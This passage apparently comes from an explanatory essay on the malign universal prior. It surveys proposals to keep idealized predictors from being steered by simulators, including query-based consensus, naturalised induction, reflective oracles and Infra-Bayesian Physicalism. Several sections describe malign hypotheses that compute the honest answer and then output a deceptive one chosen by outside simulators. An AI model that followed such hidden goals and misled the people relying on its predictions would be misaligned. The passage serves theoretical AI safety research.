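If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, that comes to about 10 + 1,000 questions. Christiano accepted the result but thought that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more, which would mean at least 10^30 questions. If the models take a trillion bits to describe, a 100-bit difference between the true model and a malign one would not be surprising.

Cohen guessed that the true model would be shorter than a malign one. A malign model must compute the right answer before it outputs either that answer or a wrong one, so it must contain an honest model as a part. Christiano objected that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, since a short program might generate a much longer one and run it. The number of questions therefore depends on the same uncertain comparison of program lengths as the original argument for a malign prior.

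Christiano also had two practical worries. Training a neural network usually produces one model, and running many rival models for every prediction could take a huge amount of compute. And if many AI systems stopped to wait for human help at the same moment, people might not be able to take over all their work.

### Putting the predictor inside the world

The remaining proposal changes the theory of induction. Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as an observer outside the world, so a hypothesis must also specify where in the world the predictor's data are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines naturalised induction as the problem of learning models of the world that include oneself. A predictor built this way would know from the start that its data belong to a predictor and not, say, to a cloud of dust. Simulators who target only predictors would then lose much of their advantage.

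Taylor argues that aliens could still influence the prediction. They could guess what data our predictor has received, build many predictors of the same kind, and give them the same data followed by a message of the aliens' choosing. Most predictors with that data would then belong to the aliens. Ours would know that it was a predictor but not which one, so it would predict the aliens' message. This applies Bostrom's argument about simulated people to predictors.

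Recent work on universal induction has made progress on a different part of the problem: how a predictor can model a world that contains it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions using a version of the universal prior. They compare the original AIXI to someone playing a video game from outside the screen. The obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its observations.

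Wyeth and Hutter prove that the underlying predictor can then fail at a very easy task, predicting observations that just repeat the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic worlds. An adversary might choose these action sequences, but nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself.

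*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The predictor's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain it and others like it. This would answer Wentworth's complaint that the usual guarantees fail when the world contains the predictor. But the hypotheses still include every computable universe, with more weight on the simpler ones, so they include simulations. The paper also proves that universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions than universes with dissimilar ones, so the weighting might even favour a universe in which simulators run copies of the predictor.

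*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) targets the simulators' advantage most directly of the proposals. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of computer programs together, without a pointer to any observer. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would have changed the physical world. The agent knows its own code, so it can find itself by looking for where the world runs that code.

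This only works if the agent is uncertain about what programs will output. If it knows that 2 + 2 is 4, it will conclude that every possible world runs that calculation. Ordinary probabilities don't capture the right kind of uncertainty, so the theory uses sets of probability distributions, which is what "infra-Bayesian" refers to. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this approach to agents that learn from rewards.

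Physicalism also makes some strange hypotheses much longer. If a predictor's hypotheses are about its own observations, it can express "when the camera goes black, everything changes" in very few bits. A physicalist hypothesis would need laws of physics with an exception for one particular camera, which takes far more bits. Kosoy and Appel remark that throwing a towel over a camera shouldn't change the laws of physics.

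They accept that simulators could still influence such an agent. But without the advantage of a shorter pointer, malign hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, and methods that look for agreement among hypotheses might then work. In the earlier example, the malign program was 80 bits shorter than the direct one, a difference that would require about 10^24 questions under Kosoy's querying rule. If physicalism reduced the difference to 10 bits, about a thousand would be enough. Kosoy and Appel don't estimate how large the reduction would be.

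Their theory describes an agent with goals, so using it would mean giving up on a pure predictor. It also requires that the agent never prefer a world that runs fewer computations, other things being equal. The agent therefore has to regard the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, though most people can imagine worse ones. Kosoy wrote in a review about a year later that every known way to avoid this required accepting some other strange philosophical claim.
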